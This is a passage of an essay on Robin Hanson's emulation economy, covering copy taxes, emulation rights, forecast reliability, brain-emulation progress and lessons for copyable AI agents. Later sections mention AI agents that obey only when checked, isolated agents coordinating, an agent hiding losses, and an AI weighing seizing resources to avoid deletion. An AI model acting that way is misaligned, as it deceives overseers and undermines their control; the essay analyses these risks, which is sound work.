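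Hughes and Hanson disagreed about whose interests governments should consider when deciding whether to restrain copying. Hughes held that only existing people have rights, so preventing a copy from being made wrongs nobody. Hanson thought that creating someone with a life worth living is good, and that this counts against a policy that prevents vast numbers of lives, though not necessarily decisively. In the invented economy, the wage floor would give 316 million emulations an extra $5,000 each and prevent about 1.5 billion others from existing.

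Hanson also asked whom Hughes meant by the poor. A clan of a million members who own $1,000 each is ten times richer than a clan of 100 members who own $1 million each, but each of its members is a thousand times poorer. In his book, Hanson warns that redistribution between families, the kind that governments have usually pursued, could therefore take from poor emulations and give to rich ones.

Hughes replied that transferring money from "Rich to Poor" would be enough, and that he could favour rough equality without settling every case. That is reasonable as a statement of values, but anyone writing a tax law has to decide whether to count clans or individuals. Hanson leaned towards counting individuals, because he expected copies to diverge quickly. He also thought that humans who refused to become cheaper emulations would have a weaker claim to help, though a human who believed that emulation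 would kill her could hardly accept that.

### Rights for minds that can be copied

Legal personhood would let an emulated lawyer own property, sue her employer and quit. But courts could protect her only if someone could find out what was happening inside private computers. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively argue that society must be able to monitor any hardware that could run such minds, even if it is privately owned. They suggest an equivalent of child protection services for digital minds.

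A right to quit does little for workers whom employers chose because they never want to leave. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass whose members all consent. They therefore think nobody should make a mind that will probably suffer, even if it would endorse the decision. Applying this rule would require someone to judge how miserable the mind was without relying on its word alone. A protected endowment would make the right to quit more useful to workers who do want to leave, by paying for hardware to run on elsewhere.

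Equal rights would also give emulations a claim to public money. Suppose a government spends $30 billion a year on a basic income of $30,000 for each of a million humans. If nearly 1.8 billion emulations qualified for equal payments, the same budget would give everyone about $17 a year. Humans would also lose out if the money went where it would sustain the most life, because one human's $30,000 could support six emulations for a year. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a government would have to favour humans, restrict copying or do some of both. *Superintelligence* likewise notes that a guaranteed standard of living would require some form of population control.

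Votes raise a similar problem, since a clan could win an election by making more voters. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. If the lawyer made 999 copies, each of the thousand would have a thousandth of a vote. This would remove the incentive to copy before an election, but a copy who had lived independently for 50 subjective years would still have almost no say. Hughes suggests a legislature with one chamber representing personalities and another representing bodies. Large clans would dominate the second chamber but not the first, so large clans and everyone else could not easily pass laws against each other.

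Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise on dividing resources. Giving 99.99% to digital minds that turn resources into wellbeing very efficiently, and 0.01% to humans, would produce almost as much total wellbeing as giving those minds everything. It could also be very good for humans, because if the economy had grown a million-fold, 0.01% of it would equal 100 times today's output. The agreement would be hard to keep once digital minds vastly outnumbered humans, so Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold it.

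*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that the original paper conflates the claim that one digital mind might benefit more than a human from the same resources with the claim that many digital minds might together outweigh humans. Much of the case for emulations rests on their numbers and low running costs. Someone who rejects adding up many individuals' small claims could therefore accept that emulations are people without giving them nearly everything.

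### Choosing templates and spreading ownership

Before the transition, scanning companies and their investors could follow Shulman's advice to choose the first emulations for good character. This would not require a world government, but competition could undo the selection if those emulations cost more to employ than their rivals. The selection would have a more lasting effect if the chosen emulations became the officials who enforced a tax or quota, or the voters who kept it in force.

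Choosing people with good characters also avoids an ethical problem that Shulman and Bostrom raise about designing a new mind's preferences so that it will consent to an arrangement, because volunteers already have preferences. The problem would return if employers later adjusted those preferences.

Spreading ownership of capital would protect humans without raising the cost of copies. If the million human workers in the invented economy together owned 1.7% of the fixed capital, each would receive about $1,130 a year from it before emulations arrive and about $101,000 a year afterwards, enough to replace a worker's entire wage. The government would only need to distribute the shares and protect them from theft or confiscation.

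Timing is the main difficulty, because people need the assets before they lose their wages. Someone who received shares years in advance might sell them to pay a debt, then demand help when emulations arrived. The shares would also have to include whatever became scarce. Hanson pointed out that tax laws encourage people to put too much of their wealth into property, which leaves them exposed if their house loses value. Hughes distrusted reliance on the stock market, but said he would welcome a plan to give everyone in rich and poor countries shares in mutual funds.

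The shares would protect humans but do nothing for emulations, who would still earn only their running costs. They would also give humans a strong reason to vote against higher pay for emulations, because the $10,000 wage floor would cut the income from each worker's shares from $101,000 to about $36,000.

### Delay and segregation

Hanson thought that banning emulation would only postpone it. Without a world government or strong treaties, some country would develop the technology, and even a world government might fail to stop people from making copies secretly. He also expected delay to make the transition more sudden and more unequal, with a greater risk of military and social conflict.

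These are reasons not to postpone the first emulations, but they don't justify a government letting the number of copies grow as fast as possible afterwards. A country could start early, while hardware was expensive, and then issue copying permits gradually. That would partly meet Hughes's demand for a slower transition, but the country would still risk falling behind less patient rivals.

Hanson also opposed sending emulations into space, under the sea or out of sight to avoid upsetting people. He expected more violence between groups that live apart, as neighbouring nations or slaves and their owners do, so he wanted emulations to borrow and trade through the same institutions as everyone else. He warned against treating them as property or taxing them especially heavily, which limits how far a government could take his own proposed tax on copies.

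His historical comparison can't establish that separation causes the violence, because groups that already distrust each other often choose to live apart. Russell Wallace, another participant in the email discussion, suggested that a powerful and friendly AI could keep emulations and humans in separate regions and stop either from interfering with the other. Hughes objected that outsiders sometimes have good reason to interfere, for example when a region violates its residents' rights, and that whoever enforced the border would have to be accountable.

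Shared institutions would also have to work at very different speeds. A human and an emulation could borrow from the same bank even if they could hardly hold a conversation, but a six-month lawsuit would last 500 subjective years for an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed. Emulations would want fast judges, and humans would have to trust a court that could hear a case and reject an appeal in less than an hour.

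## How far the forecasts can be trusted

A tax on copies is worth designing only if emulations arrive and their economy resembles the one Hanson describes. In *The Age of Em*, he assumes one new technology, cheap emulation, and applies standard results from many sciences to a world that has it. Where those results allow several arrangements, he usually assumes that competition will lead to the most efficient one.

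Alexander's Slate Star Codex review quotes a typical example of this reasoning. Research on artists suggests that experimental painters do their best work between about 46 and 52, and conceptual painters between 24 and 34. Hanson concludes that the vast majority of working emulations will be near the peak age for their job. An employer who can copy a painter at any age has little reason to choose a copy from outside her best years. But this conclusion holds only if emulated brains age as biological ones do and someone saved a snapshot during those years.

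Hanson expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% once he allows for the chance that they don't. He doesn't claim that most of the book will come true. His figures imply roughly a one in three chance that the assumptions hold if the book is useless whenever they fail, or a 20% chance if it is still useful in 5% of those situations. Both figures are minimums, so these implied chances are only a rough guide to how likely he thought the assumptions were. "Useful" is also a loose standard, since judges could disagree about a forecast that got emulations' wages right and their family lives wrong.

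### The record of earlier forecasts

Hanson defends long-range forecasting by citing past successes. One study scored a thousand technology forecasts and found them significantly more accurate than chance, even 10 to 25 years ahead. *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, was 80% correct about computers and communication and 50% correct about other technology. Hanson also worked on Xanadu, an early hypertext project, and says its members anticipated many key features of the Web. His longest-range example is a 1900 article in which the engineer John Watkins described life a century later.

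Alexander went through Watkins's 28 predictions and judged only eight to be even somewhat right. Watkins foresaw telephones that could call anywhere and cameras that could send pictures across the world. He also expected strawberries as large as apples, cities with all their traffic underground, and an alphabet without C, X or Q. Alexander marked generously, giving Watkins credit for predicting taller Americans even though Watkins predicted in the same sentence that their life expectancy would be fifty.

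Eight out of 28 is 29%, almost exactly Hanson's figure, but the match means little. Watkins was mostly right when he took a technology slightly beyond those of his time and said people would have it. *The Age of Em* takes its main technology as given and forecasts the society around it, and Watkins's record on that kind of forecast is discouraging. Hanson's other successes were forecasts of only about 10 to 30 years ahead, and Alexander notes that most were simple numerical estimates. Hanson's task is easier than Watkins's in one way, because he can be right about what an emulation economy would be like even if there never is one, while Watkins had to guess which technologies would arrive.

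### Five random pages

Caplan came closest to testing the book's details. In 2016 he said that if employers copied the most robot-like people and enslaved them, at least 90% of the details would be wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan reported on Econlib that a random number generator had picked pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336, which are in the parts on economics, organisation and sociology. After checking them, he lowered his estimate to 80%.

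Hanson did his own count on Overcoming Bias. Caplan had commented on 23 quotations. Hanson set aside four because Caplan had misread two, objected to a word in a third and said he couldn't judge the fourth. Of the remaining 19, Caplan accepted seven and rejected 12, or 63%. Half of the rejections came from the dispute about whether emulations would be docile. Hanson wrote that without that dispute, Caplan would have found him only 31% wrong.

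Neither Caplan's nor Hanson's summary quite fits the count. Even if the four quotations that Hanson set aside all went against him, Caplan would have accepted seven of 23, which makes the book 70% wrong. Hanson gets 31% by counting the six docility claims as correct. Leaving them out gives six rejections out of 13, or 46%.

Eight of Caplan's 12 rejections come from his view that emulations would be docile slaves. They include two forecasts about the share of income that humans would control, which he rejected because he expected emulations to own nothing. The other four rejections concerned the size of cities, the security of computers, and whether innovation comes mainly from many small improvements.

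The audit couldn't show whether the book was true, since there is no emulation economy to compare it with. In a summary of the debate on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says the test he cares about is how well he applied the academic consensus to his assumptions, but a page could pass that test perfectly even if the world it describes never exists.

### When a claim needs several things to be true

Take the claim that one-hour copies of a few lawyers will do most legal work. It needs at least five assumptions:

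1. Emulations arrive before AI that could do the work.
2. Governments allow free copying.
3. Engineers can't simply remove a mind's need for rest.
4. Some excellent lawyers will accept ending after an hour.
5. Most legal work divides into pieces of about that length.

Suppose each is 80% likely, given that the ones before it are true. The chance that all five hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

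So someone who thinks every assumption is probably right should still think the claim is probably wrong.

| Chance of each assumption | Three needed | Five needed | Ten needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34% | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |

This arithmetic can understate a claim's chances, because the claim may come true for other reasons. For example, law firms might use short-lived copies to protect their clients' secrets, even if lawyers' fatigue were easy to fix. If a second, independent set of reasons also had a 33% chance of holding, the claim's overall chance would be 55%.

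Claims that share assumptions tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose a book makes 100 claims, and each needs the same four assumptions plus one of its own, with every assumption 80% likely to hold. On average, 33 claims will be right. But there is a 59% chance that a shared assumption fails and nearly all the claims are wrong, and a 41% chance that all four hold and about 80 claims are right. Caplan's rejections show the same pattern, since most of them came from one disagreement. An average score for the whole book is therefore a poor guide to any particular claim.

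### Which claims need the least

The claims that require the fewest assumptions, such as the fall in wages, follow from cheap copying alone. They could still be wrong, but readers can judge how likely that is without a theory of personality.

Many of the book's most memorable forecasts also depend on minds staying human, including those about tasks kept to an hour by human tiredness, peak ages for each career, trust within clans, and love affairs. Caplan complained on Econlib that the whole analysis tacitly assumes emulations are as human as its readers. Alexander suspected that Hanson kept them human because people enjoy stories about people, the same reason *Star Wars* kept human pilots in its starfighters. Hanson replied that such habits help people work. That reply makes these forecasts more convincing for the early years than for later ones.

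Claims about particular institutions are the least secure. Hanson expects emulations to make decisions using *prediction markets*, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Alexander points out that Hanson invented these markets and has promoted them for decades with mixed success. If competition reliably picked efficient institutions, firms might have adopted them already. Watkins made the same kind of mistake when he expected English to drop three letters because they were inefficient.

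Hanson can answer that competition would be fiercer among emulations. On one of the five audited pages, he expects their economy to replace inefficient arrangements more aggressively than today's does, and Caplan called this reasonable. The argument works best for firms, which can go bankrupt and be replaced by better ones. It is weaker for legal systems, because they rarely have rivals that can take over their customers, and the people who benefit from the present rules can vote or lobby to keep them.

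### Would emulation come before AI?

Forecasts that depend on human-like workers hold only if emulations arrive before AI of similar ability. By Alexander's account, Hanson thought emulation plausible in roughly a century, and acknowledged that AI researchers generally expected human-level AI in less than 50 years. He set aside their estimates and relied on informal conversations, in which experienced researchers typically said their own fields had come 5 to 10% of the way to human ability in 20 years. Hanson concluded that human-level AI would probably take at least 400 years. At a steady pace, 5% every 20 years implies 400 years, but 10% implies only 200.

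AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* explains why Hanson distrusted the surveys. Researchers give different dates when the question is rephrased, for example as when most people will lose their jobs, and people are overconfident about anything abstract and distant. But how far AI still is from human ability is also abstract, so Hanson's own question has the same weakness.

Alexander objected that Hanson had applied a stricter standard to AI than to emulation. Hanson had dismissed surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, but for emulation he relied on a few enthusiastic futurists and apparently asked no neuroscientists. Hanson had also assumed that extra money would hardly speed up AI research, citing a study of government spending on crop research. Alexander added that engineers usually succeed without copying biology. They built cars without imitating muscle and power stations without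 imitating how cells release energy.

In his response on Overcoming Bias, Hanson claimed more expertise about what would happen if cheap emulations were the next huge social change than about how likely that was. It is reasonable for him to focus on the consequences and leave the likelihood to others, but the book's most important premise, that cheap emulations will be the next huge change, then has the weakest support.

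Ten years later, the 400-year estimate looks badly wrong. At the pace Hanson's researchers described, AI should have covered only another 2.5 to 5% of the distance to human ability since 2016. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, notes that AI passed the bar exam in March 2023, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 and gold a year later, and helped to write new mathematical proofs in 2025. Passing exams is not the same as doing a lawyer's job, but these results are very hard to reconcile with progress of at most 5%.

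### Where brain emulation stands

In 2016 Alexander said that AI researchers were beating chess grandmasters while emulation researchers struggled to make a worm wriggle, but the emulated worm now wriggles. The table combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues, Schons (2026) in *Building Brains on a Computer*, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo that its author wrote with help from an AI model.

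| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | What models do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Complete, for about ten worms | Crawl in a simulated world, but can't learn |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Reproduce some feeding and grooming responses |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% | Imitate small regions, such as part of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth | Run the full number of neurons with mostly guessed wiring |

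The human model ran in 2024 at Fudan University on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. It took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. Researchers estimated its wiring from a brain scan a million times too coarse to show single cells, so the simulation was much more a test of the hardware than a copy of anyone's mind.

The fly is a better guide to how far emulation has come. In a 2024 model from Berkeley, researchers stimulated simulated sugar-sensing neurons, and the signal spread through the mapped wiring to a neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. The map supplied the connections and the number of contacts between cells, but every neuron had the same firing threshold and timing. Researchers then tested the model's predictions by activating the named cells in live flies, and some predictions were right and others wrong, according to *Можно ли запустить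 мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. Schons adds that researchers had to silence most of the virtual brain to keep it from disturbing the feeding response.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected this kind of model to a virtual body that walked, groomed and fed. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had published the brain model but not the link between brain and body, which was the new part. Eon planned to emulate a mouse within two years.

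A more complete map appeared in September, with about 166,700 neurons, including the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (新智元, 2026) reports that the map took ten years and 44 person-years of manual checking. A graduate student, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had the map steering a fly in the game *Minecraft* in two days. Mineault looked into similar demonstrations and found that most did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The creator of one, in which a fly plays the rhythm game *Beat Saber*, said the system had learned a single track and made little use of what the fly saw.

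### What is still missing

A wiring map doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience. Researchers could infer some of this by recording a living brain, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. The best figure for the worm is about half. Schons blames the worm's wriggling, since its head swings nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls. The lack of a convincing digital worm is therefore weaker evidence against emulating larger animals than it seems.

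Learning is a more serious gap for the economic argument. According to the 2026 memo, most brain models keep the strength of every connection fixed, so they might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but can't form new memories. An emulated lawyer with this limitation would lose track of a contract while reading it. Even a copy that runs for only an hour must learn during that hour to do its job.

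Brain mapping has become much cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that human checking alone would add $7 billion to $21 billion to the cost of mapping a mouse brain, and that the project could take 17 years. Schons now thinks that about $100 million and five years would be enough, thanks to better software for tracing neurons and a method of swelling brain tissue so that ordinary microscopes can see its connections. He expects an accurate emulation of a fly or young fish in three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s, and a human by the late 2040s at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. These dates are optimistic, and he says the human one could slip by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also suggests that a human brain simulation is a few decades away.

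Emulation may therefore arrive sooner than the century Hanson allowed, but still come after AI that matches people. The memo predicts such AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Even if it arrived tomorrow, the memo estimates that it would need about a year or more to produce a human emulation, because tissue takes time to prepare and researchers would want to test the method on mice first. Emulations would then enter an economy in which AI was already competing for their jobs.

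The first emulations would also not be the kind of worker Hanson's forecast assumes. Schons expects them to combine data from many brains, so they would not have any particular person's memories or personality. In Hanson's scenario, employers copy an outstanding lawyer because she already knows the law. A generic emulation would have to learn it, which today's models can't do.

Emulations would also be expensive to run. The memo's central estimate is that one emulation running at human speed would need the equivalent of 20,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia processor used for AI. If each cost $2 an hour to rent, the emulation would cost about $350 million a year, which is 70,000 times the $5,000 in the invented wage example. If costs halved every two years, they would take about 32 years to fall to $5,000, and until then only a few extraordinary minds would be worth running.

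Hanson was still presenting the scenario in 2026, at an event in Puerto Rico. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a summary of his position in which he expects the world economy to begin another great acceleration "sometime in the next few centuries". A grant proposal published by Open Philanthropy describes a plan for him to do a similar analysis of a world dominated by AI software rather than emulations, again assuming that no single group controls it.

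## What carries over to copyable AI agents

Nobody has emulated a person, but companies already copy AI workers. An *AI agent* is an AI model that works on a task using tools such as a web browser or code editor. The model's skills are in a file of learned numbers called *weights*. An operator can copy this file like any other, run many sessions from it at once, and end each session when its task is done.

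Short-lived copies are already in use. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes "agent harnesses", programs such as Claude Code and Codex that break a large project into tasks a model can handle. Hanson's software developer, who splits into one copy per module, works in much the same way. But an AI agent doesn't get tired, so replacing it with a rested copy gains nothing, and the main gain comes from running several at once.

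| Assumption about emulations | Does it hold for today's AI agents? |
|---|---|
| Operators can copy a trained worker cheaply | Yes |
| Many copies run at once, and some end after one task | Yes |
| Workers have human motives and want to survive | Not by inheritance, though training might produce similar behaviour |
| The worker agrees to be copied and keeps her pay | No, the owner decides and collects the money |
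| Engineers can hardly redesign a mind | No, developers change models by training them |
| A copy's experience disappears when it ends | Partly, since developers can train later models on records of its work |
| Many suppliers compete | Partly, since few companies can afford to build the most capable models |

The possible number of agents is already very large. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, projected shipments of computer memory from 2025 to 2027, worked out how many AI chips that memory could supply, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the result at 33 to 171 million of the most capable agents running at once. If they ran all week, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

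These figures count hours of work without adjusting for quality, and slow construction of data centres could delay reaching them. Emulations would need far more hardware. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world's data centres hold about 20 million AI chips. By the 2026 memo's estimate, running one emulation at human speed would take 20,000 H100s, so all these chips could run only about 1,000 emulations if each chip matched an H100.

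### Where the worker's pay goes

The emulated lawyer stopped copying herself when pay fell below the least she would accept. An AI agent has no such minimum, so its operator starts another copy whenever the work is expected to earn more than the computing would cost. Lenders therefore don't have to search for unusual minds that will work for very little.

Agents are also property, as Caplan expected emulations to be. Suppose an unpaid agent does legal work on contracts worth $100,000 a year, using computing that costs $5,000. If only one developer has a model good enough for the job, it can charge nearly the full $100,000. If several do, competition pushes the price towards $5,000, and law firms or their clients keep the difference. If chips are scarce, developers bid up the rent on them, and the chips' owners take much of the money.

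Technology executives argue that whoever has the most computing power will build the best AI and capture the most profit, according to Satariano and colleagues. But chips could become too plentiful. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. By comparison, the leading developers' revenues would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if they kept growing fivefold a year. Unless demand grows much faster than that, either prices will fall or machines will stand idle.

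Model developers are in the same position as a clan that has paid for expensive training. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to train and 100 million agents use it. To repay the training, each agent must earn $50 above its running costs before rivals catch up, which is a rate of $50 a year if the model stays ahead for a year but $200 a year if it stays ahead for only three months. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* likewise argues that advanced models in general may not keep their advantage long enough to bring large profits.

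### How fast AI work is getting cheaper

In September 2026 Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they found the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They counted all the *tokens* it used, the short pieces of text that developers charge for. OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 per question to reach a certain score on a test of graduate-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004.

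The cost of a given level of AI performance falls more slowly as that level ages. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the cost drops about 66% a quarter when the level is new and 32% a quarter two years later. One possible explanation is that the first developer to reach a level can charge extra until competitors arrive, but the study didn't test this.

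Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used a different measure, the list price per token at equal quality, and found a much slower fall of about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%). The fall came from better models entering the market at similar prices, while developers hardly cut the prices of models already on sale. The quality-adjusted price did not fall in the last seven months.

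A lower price per token doesn't guarantee cheaper work, because a model with half the price per token may use twice as many tokens. Zhu's first version included a result on the price of a finished task, but Zhu withdrew it in the revised paper. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and the data can't show whether the price of a finished task rose or fell. The data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest at each level, so they don't contradict Emberson and Roodman.

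A task that costs $100 today would cost about $8 in a year at Epoch AI's rate. At Zhu's rate it would cost $60, if the number of tokens stayed the same. The $8 figure applies to a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, which few buyers do.

Both studies measure quality by test scores, which are a poor substitute for office work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compares models with human labour more directly. It estimates that at the task length where frontier models succeed half the time, an attempt costs about 3% of what a person would charge. A task that a person would do for $100 would then take two attempts on average and cost $6. But if someone has to spend $20 worth of time checking each attempt, the total rises to $46, of which $40 is for checking. Cheap agents can therefore raise demand for people who can check their work, as long as it still needs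 checking.

AI's effect on employment has been uneven so far. In a survey of 1,106 employed Americans by Epoch AI and Ipsos, one in five said AI now did work they used to hand to a colleague or contractor. In August 2026 the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, but reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. That gap would make sense if agents mainly took over the short, supervised tasks that firms give to beginners. These effects are still far from pushing wages down to the cost of computing.

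### Training obedience and sharing lessons

Hanson and Caplan argued about whether employers could find people who were both docile and productive. An AI developer can instead reward a model for both obedience and initiative during training and adjust the balance between them. We can therefore learn little about what AI agents will be like from Hanson's evidence about billionaires and heads of state.

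Developers also can't easily see what a model has learned in training. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that machine learning often leaves an agent's goals opaque, so it may not behave as economic theory predicts. A developer that rewards an agent for looking obedient might produce one that obeys only when it is likely to be checked. Hanson could consult a century of research on human workers, but researchers who study AI agents have to test each new model, though they can run the same test on thousands of identical copies.

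AI developers can also keep experience better than a clan of emulations that resets its members. A developer can collect records from thousands of agents, train the next model on the useful records, and replace every copy with that model. If 10,000 agents each come across one unusual contract clause a month, the next model can learn from all 10,000 clauses. However, clients may refuse to share their records, and a mistake learned in training would spread to every copy.

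Agents may also cooperate when nobody wants them to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had coordinated.

### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, extends the selection argument from emulations to AI. Natural selection needs only three conditions, and he thinks AI will meet all of them:

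1. **Variation.** Agents differ in their goals, abilities and constraints.
2. **Retention.** New agents resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, modify or imitate what already works.
3. **Differential fitness.** Some kinds of agent spread faster than others.

He then argues that selection usually favours selfish behaviour. One company might tell its agents never to break the law, while another tells them only not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents have more options, so they will sometimes earn more, and competitors will copy them. Even if some developers build agents that care about people, others could outcompete them with agents that don't.

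Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly, for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. An agent that does a job well enough to put someone out of work often counts as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also includes AI that helps people develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. Selection could favour selfishness in this sense without producing agents that lie or seek power, so the claim that it would produce such agents needs further argument.

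One of Hendrycks's examples suggests a milder outcome. Chrome displaced Internet Explorer because people found it faster and more secure, so customers' choices gave them a better browser. Hendrycks would answer that agents can also spread by only appearing useful, which is more likely where customers can't judge the work. Anyone can notice that a browser is slow, but a company may not discover for years that its accounting agent has been hiding losses.

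Selection also needs inherited differences, and a million sessions running the same weights have none. Users can create some variation by giving their agents different instructions, but only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so the effect of competition depends largely on which models those companies choose to train.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the central equation of evolution, separates the two influences. If z is a trait, w is how much each variant multiplies and w̄ is the average of w, then

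change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

The first term is selection among variants, and the second is change within each variant, which here means retraining. Suppose half of all agents never cut legal corners (z = 0) and half always do (z = 1), and that the second group wins 10% more business. Selection alone raises the average rate of corner-cutting from 50% to 52.4%. If the developer of the second group fears a fine and retrains its agents to cut corners half as often, the average falls to 26%.

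In this example, one decision by a developer has about 11 times the effect of a round of selection. But a developer that is losing customers may also retrain its agents to cut more corners. Competition would then affect the agents mainly through the choices of a few companies, which are easier to regulate than a population of organisms. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent the competitive struggle that drives selection.

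### Firms and markets run by agents

Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) quotes an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks people focus too much on how clever a single AI will be. He expects the larger change to come from firms whose workers and managers are all AIs. Such a firm could copy its best employee, merge what different employees know, or *distil* one by training a cheaper model to imitate it. Hanson's standard scenario allows only copying.

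A firm can't speed up every project by adding copies. In July 2026 Phil Trammell argued in a report for Epoch AI that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining work might hold back even millions of virtual researchers. In the earlier merger example, where a lawyer reads the file for ten hours before 100 copies each draft a clause, the job takes 11 hours from start to finish. Another 900 copies wouldn't shorten it unless they could split up the reading or the drafting of each clause. Faster thinking would help, and AI firms may find better ways to divide work, but Patel's argument holds only if they do so across most of what a company does.

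Agents from different firms would also trade with one another. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, call this layer of the economy a "sandbox economy". They expect one to emerge without much planning and to be closely connected to the human economy, so a crash among agents could spread to humans. They propose designing these markets deliberately, with auctions to divide resources fairly, "mission economies" that direct agents towards shared goals, and systems for establishing trust and accountability.

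Copying complicates the auctions. If every agent received 100 credits to bid with, a user who started 1,000 agents would have 100,000 credits. Giving each human user a fixed budget would prevent this, just as sharing one vote among copies would stop a clan from gaining votes by making more copies. But a fixed budget would require a reliable way to tell which person each agent worked for. Separating the agents' market from the ordinary economy would limit the damage from a crash, but the agents would lose access to most of the customers who make their work valuable.

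### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if no AI ever tried to seize power. Its premise is that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. People can buy what they want largely because employers need their work.

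If AI does the work, most income no longer goes to workers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens, and companies can use their growing wealth to push laws and public opinion towards further automation. Each change makes the next harder to resist. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would leave fewer of them able to supervise it.

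Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, like the biological investors who earn 50% a month while the emulation economy doubles. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and even necessities become unaffordable.

Emulations would own what they saved, whereas the profits of AI agents go to human shareholders, who can spend them on human purposes. Automation alone therefore explains how most people could lose influence to a few owners. The owners would lose influence too only if they handed over their spending and investment decisions, or failed to control the systems making those decisions. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen because AI work would be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely.

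*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. A society in which millions lose their jobs might stop building data centres long before that process was complete. Satariano and colleagues report that protests over electricity prices and water have already made data centres an issue in the November 2026 US midterm elections. However, protests in one country might only move construction elsewhere, as might strict rules on emulations.

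Some people would not mind if AI eventually replaced humanity. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, asks them whether they would give him all their possessions, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #4*. Someone could consistently refuse and still welcome AI successors, perhaps because she thinks they would have better lives than Duvenaud. But his question does help distinguish accepting that others will inherit the world from not caring who they are.

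### Should AI agents own what they earn?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose changing who gets the money by giving AIs economic rights, such as the right to make contracts. They expect future AIs with human-level abilities to have long-term goals that people don't share. *Beyond Control*, a forum post on their article, explains that they model people and AIs as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer being at peace than at war. Salib and Goldstein argue that existing law makes this dilemma worse and that economic rights would give AIs a reason to cooperate.

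Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of seizing resources worth $100 billion, and its owners will delete it if it fails. The attempt is worth $50 billion on average. If the AI owns nothing, it gains nothing from peace. But if it can earn and keep $10 billion a year by trading with people, after five years it will have made as much as it could expect from the attack. Salib and Goldstein base their case on human safety rather than AI welfare, so it doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

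The argument holds only if people have something worth buying. If human work became nearly worthless and trade brought the AI only $1 billion a year, the AI would need 50 years of peace to gain as much as it would by attacking. An AI that became more certain of winning would also have less reason to wait. Hanson's hope that emulations would respect human property has the same weakness, although emulations might at least have human friends.

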